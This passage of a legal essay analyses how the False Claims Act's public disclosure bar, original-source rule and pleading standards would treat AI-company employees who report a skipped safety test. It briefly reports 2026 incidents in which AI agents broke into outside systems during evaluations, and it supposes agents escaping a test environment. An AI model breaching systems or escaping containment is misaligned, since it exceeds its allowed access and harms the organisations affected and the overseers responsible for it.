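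The Eleventh Circuit appears less willing to allow suits that follow earlier publicity. *Eleventh Circuit Addresses the False Claims Act Public-Disclosure Bar* (Lehm, 2025) describes a suit alleging that an airport had falsely certified compliance with federal grant conditions. Local and trade press had reported the business deal and the possible violation years earlier, and the court upheld the suit's dismissal. JAMS's *9th Circuit rejects broad public disclosure bar in whistleblower cases* reports that a month later the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against the medical device company Biotronik, despite a *New York Times* article and two earlier lawsuits. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the airport coverage had already identified the possible violation. But an employee whose company has had heavy press coverage would probably prefer to sue in California, which is in the Ninth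 Circuit.

C is in the most awkward position. Suppose the developer's safety report mentions that the test takes six weeks, and its announcements show that it released the model four weeks after training ended. Anyone who compares the dates could then make C's whole argument. To avoid the bar, C would have to say that these facts do not reveal fraud, perhaps because the company could have used more hardware to finish the test sooner. But to avoid dismissal, C must also persuade the judge that the same facts make fraud plausible. *Erskine* makes it possible to argue both, but C would need at least one important fact that is not public, such as the amount of hardware the company had reserved for the test.

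### Whether a website is "news media"

Much of what the public knows about AI safety comes from company websites, but Congress wrote "news media" into the Act in 1986, before the web existed. Nassar shows that courts have applied the phrase inconsistently. Some judges have counted a union's promotional page, a Wikipedia article and a reader's comment on a newspaper's website as news media. Others have rejected message boards, Google Maps reviews and unedited posts on a CNN site for amateur reporters.

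The most important of the broad rulings is *United States ex rel. Osheroff v. Humana* (2015), in which the Eleventh Circuit treated clinics' own websites as news media because they were meant to inform the public about the clinics' programmes. In *Erskine*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit rejected the mortgage company's argument that its own website was news media, observing that restaurants post menus online and gyms list their classes. A company's website can still qualify in some cases. If a site has mixed purposes, a judge should ask whether it mainly informs people about recent events, and whether its publisher writes mainly about itself or about others.

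The Ninth Circuit's reading is the better one. If everything online counted as news media, the limits on the other sources would mean little, because records of private lawsuits and state reports are often online too. Under New York's and Georgia's own false claims laws, information does not count as disclosed in the news media merely because someone posted it on the internet. If a developer sold a model to a New York state agency, an employee of the developer could rely on that rule in a suit under the state's law.

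### How the bar applies to AI material

No appeals court appears to have applied the bar to any of the AI documents discussed here. Some conclusions follow directly from the statute or existing decisions, and others are predictions.

**A model's published safety report** probably does not count as news media in the Ninth Circuit if it appears only on the developer's website. The developer could respond that it also runs a news page, but that page is mostly about the developer itself. In the Eleventh Circuit, *Osheroff* suggests that the report would count. Even then, it would normally reveal only X, so it should not block a suit by someone who knows that the test never happened. If an agency released its copy in response to a records request, the report would count everywhere under *Schindler*, but only for what it reveals.

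**A safety framework** is in a similar position but reveals even less. It is a promise about future testing, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the developer kept the promise or told a federal customer that it had.

**A confidential state incident report** does not trigger the bar, and this is close to settled. The report is not federal, and the state laws exempt it from public records requests. But the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has treated information as public once the responsible federal officials have it, so a state report that led to a federal investigation might trigger the bar there. Most other appeals courts require disclosure to someone outside the government.

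It is less certain whether **a congressional letter** would block a suit. The statute covers congressional reports and investigations, and in *Schindler* the Supreme Court defined "report" broadly enough to include almost anything official that gives information. A published letter from a committee investigating a developer would probably count, but it is less clear that a letter from one senator acting alone would. The letter's content may matter more than who sent it. A question about whether the developer ran a test does not reveal that it skipped the test, but a letter that repeats a whistleblower's claim that the developer skipped it would contain the allegation itself.

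It is settled that a newspaper article resulting from **a press leak** counts as earlier publicity, even if it appears in a small local paper. An article reporting that the developer had lied to a federal customer about the test would put all three employees' suits at risk, including A's, unless they qualified as original sources. An employee who wants to both speak to a journalist and sue should ask a lawyer which to do first.

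**An employee's public post** on a personal account probably does not count as earlier publicity, judging by the decisions on message boards and amateur reporting. It might count if the employee ran a regular newsletter about the AI industry, because such a newsletter reports recent events and is mostly about other people. In practice, the difference may matter for only a few hours, since journalists follow AI employees closely and any article quoting the post would count.

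**An independent evaluator's report** may or may not count as earlier publicity. A private testing organisation writes about other companies' models and decides what to publish, so it resembles a news outlet more than a developer does, but its main purpose is research. Courts have counted scientific journals as news media, and a judge might extend that to evaluations on the organisation's own website. If the evaluator is a federal body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its published report clearly counts. A report by the British government's AI Security Institute would not count as a federal report.

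### The break-ins of 2026 as a test

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The July attack on Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare breach both involved OpenAI's agents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The companies' own posts might not count as news media, but newspapers around the world covered the disclosures, so the requirement that they appear in a listed source would be easy to meet.

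Suppose a developer has such an incident months after one of its engineers warned managers that agents could escape the test environment. The managers had ignored the warning and assured a federal agency in writing that the environment was secure, and the agency bought the model partly for that reason. The engineer sues after the incident becomes public.

The developer would argue that the public already knew the essential facts because the press had reported that the environment was insecure. Under the formula, though, the coverage reveals only that the assurance was wrong, not that the developer gave it to a federal customer or that managers had reason to doubt it at the time. The earlier warning matters because a company that honestly trusts a faulty test environment has made a mistake, whereas giving the assurance despite the warning might be fraud. *Valeant* supports the engineer here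 because the missing fact in that case also concerned the company's knowledge.

The Ninth Circuit would therefore probably let the suit proceed if the complaint identified the warning, the people who received it and the later assurance. It might well dismiss a vaguer complaint alleging only that the developer sold its model as secure and the model then escaped. The Eleventh Circuit could treat the warning as extra detail about something the press had already reported, in which case the engineer would have to qualify as an original source.

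Waiting can also make a suit harder to bring. California's suit of 16 November 2026 does not itself trigger the bar because it is not a federal case, but press reports of it do count. They describe the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about safety, which is closer to a direct charge of fraud than anything in reports of the break-ins alone. An OpenAI employee who sues now would have to explain why deceiving a particular federal customer differs from misleading the public. That argument is reasonable, but the employee would not have needed it in August. If a newspaper had also reported the ignored warnings, the employee would have little to add except the contract.

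### More suits, and more relators searching public data

A sharp rise in filings has made the argument over how strict the bar should be more urgent. Relators filed 980 new qui tam suits in 2024, then a record, and 1,297 in 2025, according to *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026). Gibson Dunn reports that relators had filed more than 780 in fiscal year 2026 by April, a pace that would break the record again. Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, called this level of enforcement the "new normal" at a conference in February, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Turning Square Corners* (2026).

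Many of the new relators are outsiders. Bantz reports that the department attributes nearly half of the filings since 2024 to "data miners", who search public records for signs of fraud. The evidence that they use AI is weaker and comes mainly from lawyers who defend companies. One told Bantz that allegations that once filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations. That suggests people are using AI to write complaints, but it does not show that AI found the fraud, and insiders might use the same tools.

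*Artificial Intelligence, the False Claims Act, and the Public Disclosure Bar* (2023), an article from the law firm Wiley, suggested that using a public AI tool might trigger the bar, because developers train such tools partly on public data. This seems unlikely, since the bar depends on where facts appeared, not on how a relator found them. More practically, the article noted that a chatbot may not identify its sources. A relator who relied on one might not know whether a crucial fact came from a newspaper, which counts as public disclosure, or from an obscure web page, which may not.

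### Whether the bar should be stricter

One argument for a stricter bar is that a relator who finds fraud in public records takes up to 30 percent of money the government could have kept if its own staff had searched them. One former federal prosecutor told Bantz that he thinks the volume is overwhelming the government, and defence lawyers worry that well-funded data miners will pursue suits based on misread data after the government declines to join. Bantz describes an investigation in which the government itself had misread data about a company. The company had to respond to a subpoena, and although its explanation seems to have satisfied officials, a data miner with a financial stake might be harder to persuade.

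AI strengthens this argument. Nassar defends suits based on raw public data partly because cleaning and analysing the data takes skill and effort. Software can now do much of that work, so the public may gain less from paying for it. Insiders at AI companies also face a particular risk, because an outsider could use an AI tool to compare every developer's safety report with its release dates, arrive at C's calculation and file first. The first-to-file rule could then stop A from suing while that suit was pending. A stricter bar would make such suits easier to dismiss.

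The argument against a stricter bar is that it would also block suits by employees. Whistleblowers already risk their jobs and often their health, and Nassar argues that a higher chance of having their suits dismissed makes them less likely to come forward. A broad reading of "news media" would be especially harmful in AI, because developers publish so much about themselves. A company could mention a problem vaguely on page 150 of a safety report and later claim that it had disclosed the whole fraud. In *Schindler*, the Supreme Court rejected as speculative a similar worry that companies would request their own incriminating records to protect themselves. But AI developers already publish safety reports routinely, so they wouldn't need to take a deliberate extra step like requesting records.

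The argument against widening the bar seems stronger, because the government can already have weak suits dismissed one at a time. It sought to dismiss 25 in 2025, and Jenny said it would now routinely consider dismissal when deciding whether to join a case. In April 2026 the Justice Department also invited data miners to explain their methods, hoping to attract more reliable complaints. These measures depend on officials having the time and will to use them, which is a weakness when filings are growing this fast. But they let the government distinguish an outsider's guess from an insider's evidence. A rule that treated every website as news media could block suits based on either, and the insider would have to rely on the original-source exception.

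## The direct-knowledge rule and what replaced it

The False Claims Act does not generally require a relator to have seen the fraud. How the relator learned of it matters only when the facts are already public and the public disclosure bar would end the suit unless the relator qualifies as an original source. Until 2010, an original source needed "direct" knowledge, a requirement that excluded many people who had worked out what a company was doing without witnessing it.

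If nobody has published anything about the skipped test, C can sue based on the release schedule, and the developer cannot get the case dismissed because C lacks direct knowledge. It would have to challenge the complaint on other grounds, such as a lack of detail. Once a newspaper reports the skipped test, how C learned of it becomes critical.

### The wordings of 1986 and 2010

Under the 1986 text, an original source was someone with "direct and independent knowledge of the information on which the allegations are based" who had voluntarily given that information to the government before suing. Most courts took "direct" to mean first-hand. "Independent" meant that the knowledge did not come from the public disclosure, but some courts required more. The Third Circuit could disqualify a relator who relied on other readily available information, even if its source did not trigger the bar. For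 more than 20 years, the Ninth Circuit also required the relator to have helped make the fraud public. It dropped that requirement in *United States ex rel. Hartpence v. Kinetic Concepts* (2015) because the statute did not contain it.

Under the current text of the U.S. Code, a relator can qualify in two ways. The first is to have voluntarily told the government the information behind the claim before the facts became public. The second is to have knowledge that is "independent of and materially adds to" the public facts, and to have voluntarily given it to the government before filing. Someone who sent an early tip therefore does not have to show that it added to a later newspaper story.

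Both routes require the relator to have come forward voluntarily. In *Rockwell International Corp. v. United States* (2007), the leading case on the old wording, an association of whistleblowers' lawyers argued that information is voluntary if it was not legally compelled (Taxpayers Against Fraud, *Rockwell International Corporation v. United States of America*, outline). On that view, an employee who speaks up only after receiving a subpoena is too late. People whose job is to find fraud for the government may also fail the test. In *United States ex rel. Fine v. Chevron* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that a federal auditor had not acted voluntarily because he was paid to report what he found. An evaluator at a federal AI testing body could face the same objection, but a developer's own safety staff should not, because they do not work for the government.

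"The Government" in the Act means the federal government, so a tip to California's Attorney General or through New York's complaint portal would probably not count. A relator on the second route must also provide the information before filing, so it is not safe to rely on the written disclosure that accompanies every qui tam complaint.

### The engineer at Rocky Flats

The facts of *Rockwell* resemble an AI safety team's work more closely than the facts of most fraud cases do. From 1975 to 1989, Rockwell ran Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, for the Department of Energy. According to the government's Supreme Court brief, *Brief for the United States* (Clement, Keisler and colleagues, 2006), the department paid Rockwell's costs and a basic fee, plus a bonus every six months that depended partly on the company's environmental and safety record.

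James Stone joined the plant as an engineer in November 1980, and his duties included troubleshooting and reviewing designs for safety. In 1982 he reviewed a plan to mix toxic sludge from the plant's evaporation ponds with cement and store it as solid blocks, called pondcrete. Stone thought the pipes would not remove the sludge properly, so the mixture would be poor and the blocks would crumble. He wrote on the engineering order, "This design will not work in my opinion," and suggested a pilot operation. Rockwell went ahead without the changes he thought necessary. Stone later said his superiors had told him not to discuss the plant's environmental and safety problems with the department.

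Stone left in March 1986, before the blocks began to fail. He later told the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) about environmental crimes at the plant, and an agent used some of his information to obtain a search warrant. The FBI searched Rocky Flats on 6 June 1989. Three days later the court unsealed the agent's affidavit, and the press covered the allegations widely. Stone filed his qui tam suit on 5 July, about four weeks too late to avoid the public disclosure bar.

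Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental violations in 1992. The government at first declined to join Stone's suit, but did so in 1996. By the time of the trial, Stone and the government had a different explanation for the crumbling blocks: a new foreman had reduced the proportion of cement in the winter of 1986, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Tightens Rules Regarding Whistleblowers Who Qualify as Original Sources* recounts. The jury found Rockwell liable only over the pondcrete, for three six-month periods that began in April 1987, more than a year after Stone had left. The tripled damages were $4.17 million.

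Rockwell then asked the courts to remove Stone from the judgment. If it succeeded, it would still owe the government the same damages but would not have to pay Stone's legal fees. Stone would lose a share worth between about $626,000 and $1.04 million.

### The Supreme Court's decision

The lower courts sided with Stone. He had learned at work that the plant had safety problems, that the bonuses depended on compliance, and that his superiors wanted him to keep quiet. The appeals court thought it didn't matter that he had left before the plant began making the blocks, because he had studied the plans and knew the process was defective.

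The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two in March 2007. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion held that Stone needed direct and independent knowledge of the information behind his own allegations, both those in his first complaint and those he took to trial. The claim that won at trial was about blocks that failed after Stone had left, because of a foreman's decision he knew nothing about.

Scalia then found that Stone had predicted the blocks would fail but did not know that they had. Because Stone no longer worked at the plant, he also did not know that the stored blocks had leaked or what Rockwell had told the government about them. Scalia wrote that a relator's mistake about the cause of a hidden defect normally does not matter if he knows the defect exists, but Stone had only a prediction, and he was wrong about why the blocks would fail. The Court left open whether a correct prediction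 could ever count as direct knowledge.

Stone argued that he was at least an original source for other allegations in the case. The Court replied that a relator must qualify separately for each claim, since otherwise someone with inside knowledge of a small fraud could add a claim about a large one taken from the newspapers. It also held that the government's decision to join the case did not make up for Stone's failure to qualify, as Epstein Becker Green's *Supreme Court Rules Against Relator in Rockwell International Qui Tam Case* notes. The government kept its judgment, but Stone received nothing.

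Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented. He thought the relator had to be the source of the information behind the public allegations, regardless of which theory won at trial. Stone had spoken to the FBI before the search that produced the publicity, and Stevens would have counted that in Stone's favour.

The government had defended Stone on different grounds. Clement and colleagues argued that the original-source rule concerns where a relator's information came from, and that other rules decide whether the information is sufficient. An employee could therefore infer fraud from facts learned at work and still have direct knowledge. They also warned that relators would hesitate to cooperate if they could lose their share when government lawyers refined the case.

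Scalia was right that Stone's note could not prove what the foreman did. But the warning about cooperation also has merit. The case changed partly because the government narrowed it for tactical reasons, and Stone could hardly have known in 1989 which theory the government would prefer a decade later.

### Why a ruling about concrete matters to safety staff

Much AI safety work consists of predicting failure. An engineer may conclude that a test environment will not contain a capable agent, or that a model's safeguards will fail under sustained attack. A good warning comes before the harm, and the person who gave it may have left by the time the harm occurs.

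Suppose the engineer in the earlier example warned managers that agents could escape through a weak network filter. The engineer resigns, and six months later an agent gets out using a stolen password. The press covers the escape, and the engineer sues over the company's assurance to a federal agency that the environment was secure. Under the 1986 wording, the engineer would be close to Stone's position, having predicted an escape but been wrong about how it would happen, and having left the company before it did.

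The engineer would do better to rely on what had already happened than on a prediction that the filter would fail. For example, the statement "The filter failed two of our five trials, and my manager saw the results before the sale" stays true however the agent eventually escapes. If the company gave the agency its assurance while the engineer still worked there, the engineer might also know directly that it was misleading. Stone's claim was weaker in this respect because the jury's verdict rested on false statements made after he left.

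Some of *Rockwell* is now obsolete. Congress removed the word "direct" in 2010. The bar is now only a defence, so a developer that waited until after the verdict to raise it, as Rockwell effectively could, might have waived it. A government objection now defeats the bar, and the government supported Stone up to the Supreme Court, so he would probably keep his share today for that reason alone.

It is less clear that he would qualify as an original source. He spoke to the FBI before the publicity, but on pondcrete he had mainly given the government the order with his note on it. A court could still find that a claim about a foreman using too little cement was based on other information. The requirement to qualify for each claim also seems to survive, since the 2010 text requires courts to dismiss an "action or claim".

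The status of predictions is harder to judge. A relator who comes forward after the publicity still needs "knowledge", and a developer has good grounds under *Rockwell* to argue that a mistaken forecast is not knowledge. The route for early tips uses the broader word "information", which covers both a written warning and the measurements behind it. If a safety engineer gave both to a federal agency before the failure became public, and the failure happened much as predicted, the text seems to protect the engineer. The engineer's argument would be much weaker if the prediction proved wrong.

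### What "materially adds" means

An employee who did not tip off the government in time must add something material to what is already public. Courts agree that the addition must be significant but disagree about how much detail is enough.

The most helpful decision for insiders is *United States ex rel. Moore & Company v. Majestic Blue Fisheries* (2016), written by Judge Rendell. A treaty reserved certain Pacific tuna-fishing licences for vessels that US citizens controlled and commanded. Two companies had obtained licences by certifying that they met this condition, and a law firm alleged that a South Korean company, Dongwon, actually controlled them. The firm had discovered this while representing the widow of a captain who died when one of the ships sank.

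News articles and records released by the government had already revealed the false certifications and Dongwon's control. The Third Circuit still let the law firm sue because of what the firm had learned from documents and testimony in the widow's case. A former Dongwon executive had asked his two American daughters to set up the companies, and they put $50 into each one. The companies agreed to pay $4.4 million for each ship but never paid anything. Three Dongwon employees posed as the companies' manager, using the name "William Phil" to sound American.

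The defendants said these were only extra details of a fraud the public already knew about. Rendell answered that this reading would abolish the exception, which matters only when some of the facts are public. She borrowed a test from the rules on pleading fraud. Under that test, a relator materially adds to the public account by contributing significantly to the "who, what, when, where and how".

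The First Circuit was stricter the same year in *United States ex rel. Winkelman and Martinsen v. CVS Caremark Corporation*. The relators said that CVS, a pharmacy chain, charged members of a discount programme less than it charged the government's health programmes. They sued in August 2011, but unions and state officials had made similar accusations in 2010, as National Law Review reports. The court held that new information had to be "sufficiently significant" or "essential", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2017).

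The relators alleged that the practice had lasted longer than the public knew and gave more examples of it, but neither was enough. The court wrote that a relator who "merely adds detail or color" to a known scheme does not qualify (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Holds That for Original Source Exception to the False Claims*, 2017). It accepted that new evidence of a company's intent might be material in another case, but found it immaterial here because CVS had openly defended its pricing and everyone could see that it was acting deliberately.

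The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their definitions. The tuna evidence revealed how the companies had hidden who controlled them, while the CVS evidence added detail about a practice that CVS did not hide. A skipped safety test is usually closer to the tuna case, since the company denies it and only insiders can say who made the decision.

Other courts have widened the range of interpretations. In *United States ex rel. Reed v. KeyPoint Government Solutions* (2019), a former quality-control analyst sued a company that ran background checks for the government. The Tenth Circuit asked whether the new information was important enough to influence how the government would act. Evidence of a manager's role could often meet that test. The Seventh Circuit is much less generous. In *Bellevue v. Universal Health Services of Hartgrove* (2017), it treated allegations substantially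 similar to the public ones as unable to add anything material. Rendell rejected nearly the same reading, and she had the better argument. The bar applies only to similar allegations, so if similarity alone disqualified a relator, the second route would have almost no use.

### Knowledge from work, from colleagues and from other people's files

Employees of a large AI company may learn of a violation by reviewing a test that another team ran, or by hearing from a colleague that a manager cancelled it. The 1986 wording made it harder for such people to sue. In *United States ex rel. Schumann v. AstraZeneca* (2014), an executive at a company that managed drug benefits had learned of suspicious agreements with drug makers by reading contracts and talking to colleagues who had worked on them. The Third Circuit held that his knowledge was not direct because he had taken no part in the events.

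A year later the Sixth Circuit ruled against a former patient in *United States ex rel. Antoon v. Cleveland Clinic Foundation*. The patient suspected that his surgeon had not performed his operation, and he had built much of his case from records and his own later inquiries. LexBlog lists both decisions among the significant rulings on what counted as direct knowledge under the old text. Applied to an AI company, these rulings would have disqualified many internal auditors and safety reviewers, because their job is to examine what other people did.

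Two Third Circuit cases about law firms show the change in wording most clearly. In *United States ex rel. Stinson v. Prudential* (1991), a firm found evidence of fraud in documents from another lawsuit. The court rejected the firm as an original source because the information had reached it through two intermediaries. The firm in the tuna case also learned of the fraud from another lawsuit, but it qualified because, as Rendell explained, the knowledge now has to be independent only of the sources that trigger the bar, such as federal reports and the news media.

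Neither a colleague's account nor an internal spreadsheet is one of those sources. A safety reviewer who opens another team's evaluation file and finds no results in it therefore has independent knowledge, and so does an engineer who hears about the cancellation from A. Whether a court would accept the engineer's second-hand account as proof at trial is a separate matter.

The remaining risk is that what the employee already knew is hard to separate from the publicity. Suppose an engineer reads about the skipped test in a newspaper, searches the company's files and finds the gap. The engineer has learned something new from the files, but the developer will say that the suit is merely based on the article. A dated note or message from before the article would make that argument much harder.

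### California and New York

The state laws matter when a state or local agency has bought the model. California followed the federal change with amendments that took effect in 2013. Before then, its False Claims Act required that the relator have direct and independent knowledge and that the relator's information have prompted the investigation or report that made the facts public. Almost no one who learned of a violation second-hand could have met both conditions. The current law has the same two routes as the federal Act, except that the relator must have informed the state or the local government concerned.

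New York's False Claims Act also uses the two routes, but its rules are less strict for relators in two ways. A relator who comes forward after the publicity may give the state the information when filing the complaint instead of beforehand. Facts also do not count as public merely because an agency released them in response to a records request. C could therefore ask a New York agency for the developer's test results without the risk that a federal records request carries.

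Each law concerns a different government, so an employee whose company sells to both the federal government and California would need to inform both to be safe. Unlike the federal law, California's also counts reports by its own state and local bodies as publicity.

### A, B and C under the two wordings

Suppose a newspaper reports that the developer gave a federal agency a report describing a test that nobody ran. The article does not say who cancelled the test or when. The table shows how each employee would probably fare in a federal suit if the government did not oppose dismissal. The outcomes in the last two columns depend on whether, before the article appeared, the employee had told the federal government what they knew.

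| Employee | No earlier publicity | After the article, 1986 wording | After the article, 2010 wording, with an earlier tip | After the article, 2010 wording, without an earlier tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the meeting | No original-source test | Probably qualifies | Qualifies | Probably qualifies |
| B, with the logs | No original-source test | Doubtful | Probably qualifies | Depends on the court |
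| C, with the schedule | No original-source test | Probably fails | May qualify | Probably fails |

A saw the managers cancel the test and so had direct knowledge of the central fact. Under the old wording, the developer could have objected that A did not know who sent the report to the agency. The appeals court in *Rockwell* rejected a similar argument, but the Supreme Court counted Stone's ignorance of the false statements against him, so A had a good but not certain case. Under the present wording, A can add who made the decision, when and why. These details easily meet the Third Circuit's test and would probably satisfy the First Circuit too, because they are evidence of intent that the article lacks. The Seventh Circuit could still find them insufficient.

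B has direct knowledge of the logs but only infers that the test never ran. After the article was published, the logs would support the allegation and supply exact dates. A court that follows the tuna decision could accept the dates as the "when" of the fraud, while one that follows the CVS decision could dismiss them as detail. B's chances would improve if the logs also showed that someone had cancelled a reservation for the test, because the article does not cover how the cancellation happened.

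C gains most from an early tip. Without one, C can offer only a calculation supporting a conclusion the newspaper has already published, so C's knowledge adds almost nothing even if it is independent. If C had sent the same calculation to the Justice Department a week before the article, C would not have to add anything to what the newspaper published. The developer could still argue that a calculation is too slight to count as the information on which the claim is based, especially if the case later relied on A's account of the meeting. *Rockwell* would support that argument, but C has one advantage over Stone, because Stone's reasoning about the pipes turned out to be wrong, while C's conclusion that nobody ran the test is true.

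## What an insider's complaint must show and what an employee may copy

Even if nothing about the skipped test is public, the developer can ask the judge to dismiss a suit for lack of detail. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 9(b) requires anyone who alleges fraud to "state with particularity the circumstances constituting fraud". Courts usually take this to mean who did what, when, where and how. In most other lawsuits, a short and plain statement of the claim is enough. The stricter rule protects companies from the damage of careless fraud accusations and discourages people from suing in the hope of finding evidence later.

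The rule is more lenient about state of mind, because a plaintiff may allege knowledge "generally". But the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a bare assertion of knowledge is not enough, so a complaint needs some facts suggesting that the managers knew the report was false. A's account of the meeting would supply those facts. The law review article *Pleading Conditions of the Mind Under Rule 9(b)* criticises the Court's reading of the rule.

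The invoice is harder for an insider to show. The False Claims Act punishes false claims for payment, so many courts want details of the claim as well as of the misconduct behind it. At a large company, different people know these things. An evaluator may know that managers cancelled a test but not how the company bills its federal customers. If the agency bought the model through a cloud company, the developer's finance staff may never have seen the final bill.

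This matters most when the government declines to join. If it intervenes, it files its own complaint, using its own payment records and any documents it has compelled the developer to produce. The Attorney General may share those documents with a relator when the investigation requires it, but a relator who continues alone has no right to them.

### What the appeals courts want to know about the bill

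Jeffrey Clausen worked for a competitor of the medical testing company LabCorp. He accused LabCorp of performing unnecessary tests on nursing-home residents for about a decade and billing federal health programmes for them. His complaint described six overlapping schemes and listed patients with their tests and dates. When the trial judge asked for more, Clausen attached a blank claim form and explained how LabCorp would have filled it in. In *United States ex rel. Clausen v. Laboratory Corporation of America, Inc* (Hull, 2002), the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal of his complaint because he had not given the date or amount of a single actual bill.

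Clausen was an outsider, but courts in the Eleventh Circuit have treated insiders much the same way. Mondaq's *Alabama Court Dismisses Hospice Whistleblower Suit, Reinforcing Pleading Standards And First-to-File Protections* describes how a federal judge in Alabama dismissed a suit by two former hospice nurses in February 2026. The judge accepted that they had first-hand knowledge of the alleged schemes, which included charging for care that nobody gave. But their job was to care for patients, so they were not in a position to know that the company had submitted the claims. A safety evaluator at an AI company would be in the same position.

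The Fifth Circuit took a different view in *United States ex rel. Grubbs v. Kanneganti* (2009). A psychiatrist at a Texas hospital alleged that colleagues recorded patient visits that never took place, but he had not seen the bills. The court held that a relator can instead give particular details of a scheme, together with reliable signs that strongly suggest claims were submitted. It reasoned that doctors who faked records of visits very likely billed for them too.

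The Third Circuit adopted this approach in *Foglia v. Renal Ventures Management* (2014). Thomas Foglia, a nurse, alleged that a dialysis company took several doses from single-use drug vials and charged Medicare as if it had used a new vial for each dose. His main evidence was inventory logs showing that the clinic had used too few vials for the number of patients. The judges thought the case was close but let it continue. Foglia's logs resemble B's because both suggest that something was not done but do not record the decision behind it.

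In two defence cases, the courts differed on how closely a complaint must tie fraud to a claim for payment. In *United States ex rel. Lusby v. Rolls-Royce* (2009), an employee alleged that the company had sold the government parts that did not meet its specifications. He had never seen the bills or the certificates of compliance, but the Seventh Circuit thought it reasonable to infer that the company had certified its parts to be paid. In *84Partners v. Nuflo* (2023), a suit over parts for Navy submarines, the Eleventh Circuit held that even a widespread fraudulent practice was not enough unless the relators connected it to an actual claim.

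The Sixth Circuit also normally requires an example of a false claim, but made an exception in *United States ex rel. Prather v. Brookdale Senior Living Communities* (2016). Marjorie Prather, a nurse, reviewed the paperwork for a large backlog of Medicare claims. She did not see the final bills, but she knew how the company prepared them and could describe particular patients' files. The court held that her personal knowledge of billing practices supported a strong inference that the company had submitted those claims. At an AI company, this exception would most help someone who assembled the documents for a federal contract, and few of those people would have been at A's meeting.

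In *United States ex rel. Chorches v. American Medical Response* (2017), an ambulance worker alleged that his employer made crews rewrite reports so that trips would look medically necessary. Crews had no access to billing records. The Second Circuit let the case proceed because his allegations strongly suggested false claims and only the company had the details needed to identify them. Relators who rely on this decision have to explain why they could not get those details.

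### No ruling from the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle the matter. It turned away three petitions on 17 October 2022 (Bradley, *Supreme Court Declines to Clarify FCA Pleading Standard*, 2022). In January 2026 it refused to hear whistleblowers who had sued the hospital company Tenet (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Passes on Bid to Revive Tenet Whistleblowers’ Suit*, 2026). On 30 March 2026 it refused Barbara Senters's petition (SCOTUSblog, *United States and Georgia, ex rel. Senters v. Quest Diagnostics Inc*). No appeals court appears to have changed its standard through a full-court ruling in 2025 or 2026.

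Senters sued in 2010, alleging that Quest Diagnostics, another medical testing company, grouped tests into custom panels so that doctors ordered some tests without knowing it. She also alleged that Quest's software then billed Medicare automatically for every test in a panel. The Eleventh Circuit still would not infer that Quest had submitted false claims. According to Senters's petition, six appeals courts would have accepted that inference, three require first-hand knowledge of actual claims, and three generally require a specific false bill but allow some exceptions.

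The Tenet whistleblowers counted the split differently, as five courts against seven, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tenet Healthcare Whistleblowers Ask SCOTUS to Review Fraud Suit* (2025), while Tenet denied that there was a split. In 2022 the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, took a position similar to Tenet's, arguing that the results differed mainly because the facts did, according to LexBlog. That argument is fair for *Prather* and *Chorches*, which the Fifth Circuit would probably have decided the same way, but it is less convincing for Senters and the Alabama nurses, who would have had a much better chance in Texas or California.

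A recent decision makes the Eleventh Circuit's approach easier to satisfy. A moving company, Sedona Partners, accused competitors of falsely certifying that no American ships were available to carry federal employees' belongings. The trial judge let Sedona collect documents before ruling on the complaint, and Sedona used them to identify at least 96 shipments. The judge then struck out those details because Sedona had learned them through the lawsuit. *United States ex rel. Sedona Partners LLC v. Able Moving & Storage* (Pryor, 2025) reversed that ruling because Rule 9(b) does not restrict where a plaintiff's information comes from. This helps only if the judge allows document collection to begin early, and defendants usually ask for a delay.

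### How A, B and C would fare

The table assumes that each employee sues alone, without documents from the sales or billing staff.

| What the court requires | A, at the meeting | B, with the logs | C, with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of an actual claim (*Clausen*) | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| A scheme and reliable signs of claims (*Grubbs*, *Foglia*) | Probably passes | Uncertain | Probably fails |
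| Personal knowledge of billing (*Prather*) | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Strong inference, with details only the company has (*Chorches*) | Probably passes | Uncertain | Probably fails |

Fraud on a federal AI contract may be easier to plead than Medicare fraud. A hospital submits thousands of confidential claims, but the developer in the invented case has one federal customer and probably one contract. The government's public spending website lists most contracts, with dates and amounts. If A cited that listing to identify the money in question, a judge in the Eleventh Circuit might accept the complaint. The listing would be less useful if it named only a reseller, or if the contract covered classified work.

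A would still have to connect the false sentence to the sale. In the complaint, A could quote the published report and name the managers at the meeting, but should also state when the agency received the report and from whom. A colleague in sales may be able to supply those two details quickly.

A recent Seventh Circuit case suggests that C's difficulty is more basic. Samuel Enloe, who ran a pharmacy that served care homes, noticed that a competitor's pharmacy closed at 5:30 p.m. and did not open on Sundays. He inferred that nurses at about 40 homes must be handing out opioids at night without the pharmacist involvement he believed the law required. Maldonado (2026), in *A. Samuel Enloe v. Heritage Operations Group, LLC*, rejected this as "speculation resting on layers of assumptions". One of the three judges thought Enloe had described the alleged fraud in enough detail, and would have dismissed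 the suit only because he had not shown that the violation affected payment.

C also infers a violation from a timetable. Skadden's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Potential Path to Dismissal of Outsiders’ Qui Tam Actions* (2026) treats the ruling as a problem for people outside the company, but working inside it helps C little if the complaint contains only what an outsider could have calculated. The court contrasted Enloe with a former employee in an earlier case who also lacked billing knowledge but had described particular doctors and procedures. The hardware reservation that would help C against the public disclosure bar might help here too.

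### Why strict courts encourage copying

A lawyer preparing A's case for the Eleventh Circuit would want an invoice, but A's ordinary work would never involve opening one. A might lose the case without an invoice, but searching the billing system for one might break company rules or even computer-access laws. Strict pleading standards therefore push employees towards the kind of copying that is most legally risky.

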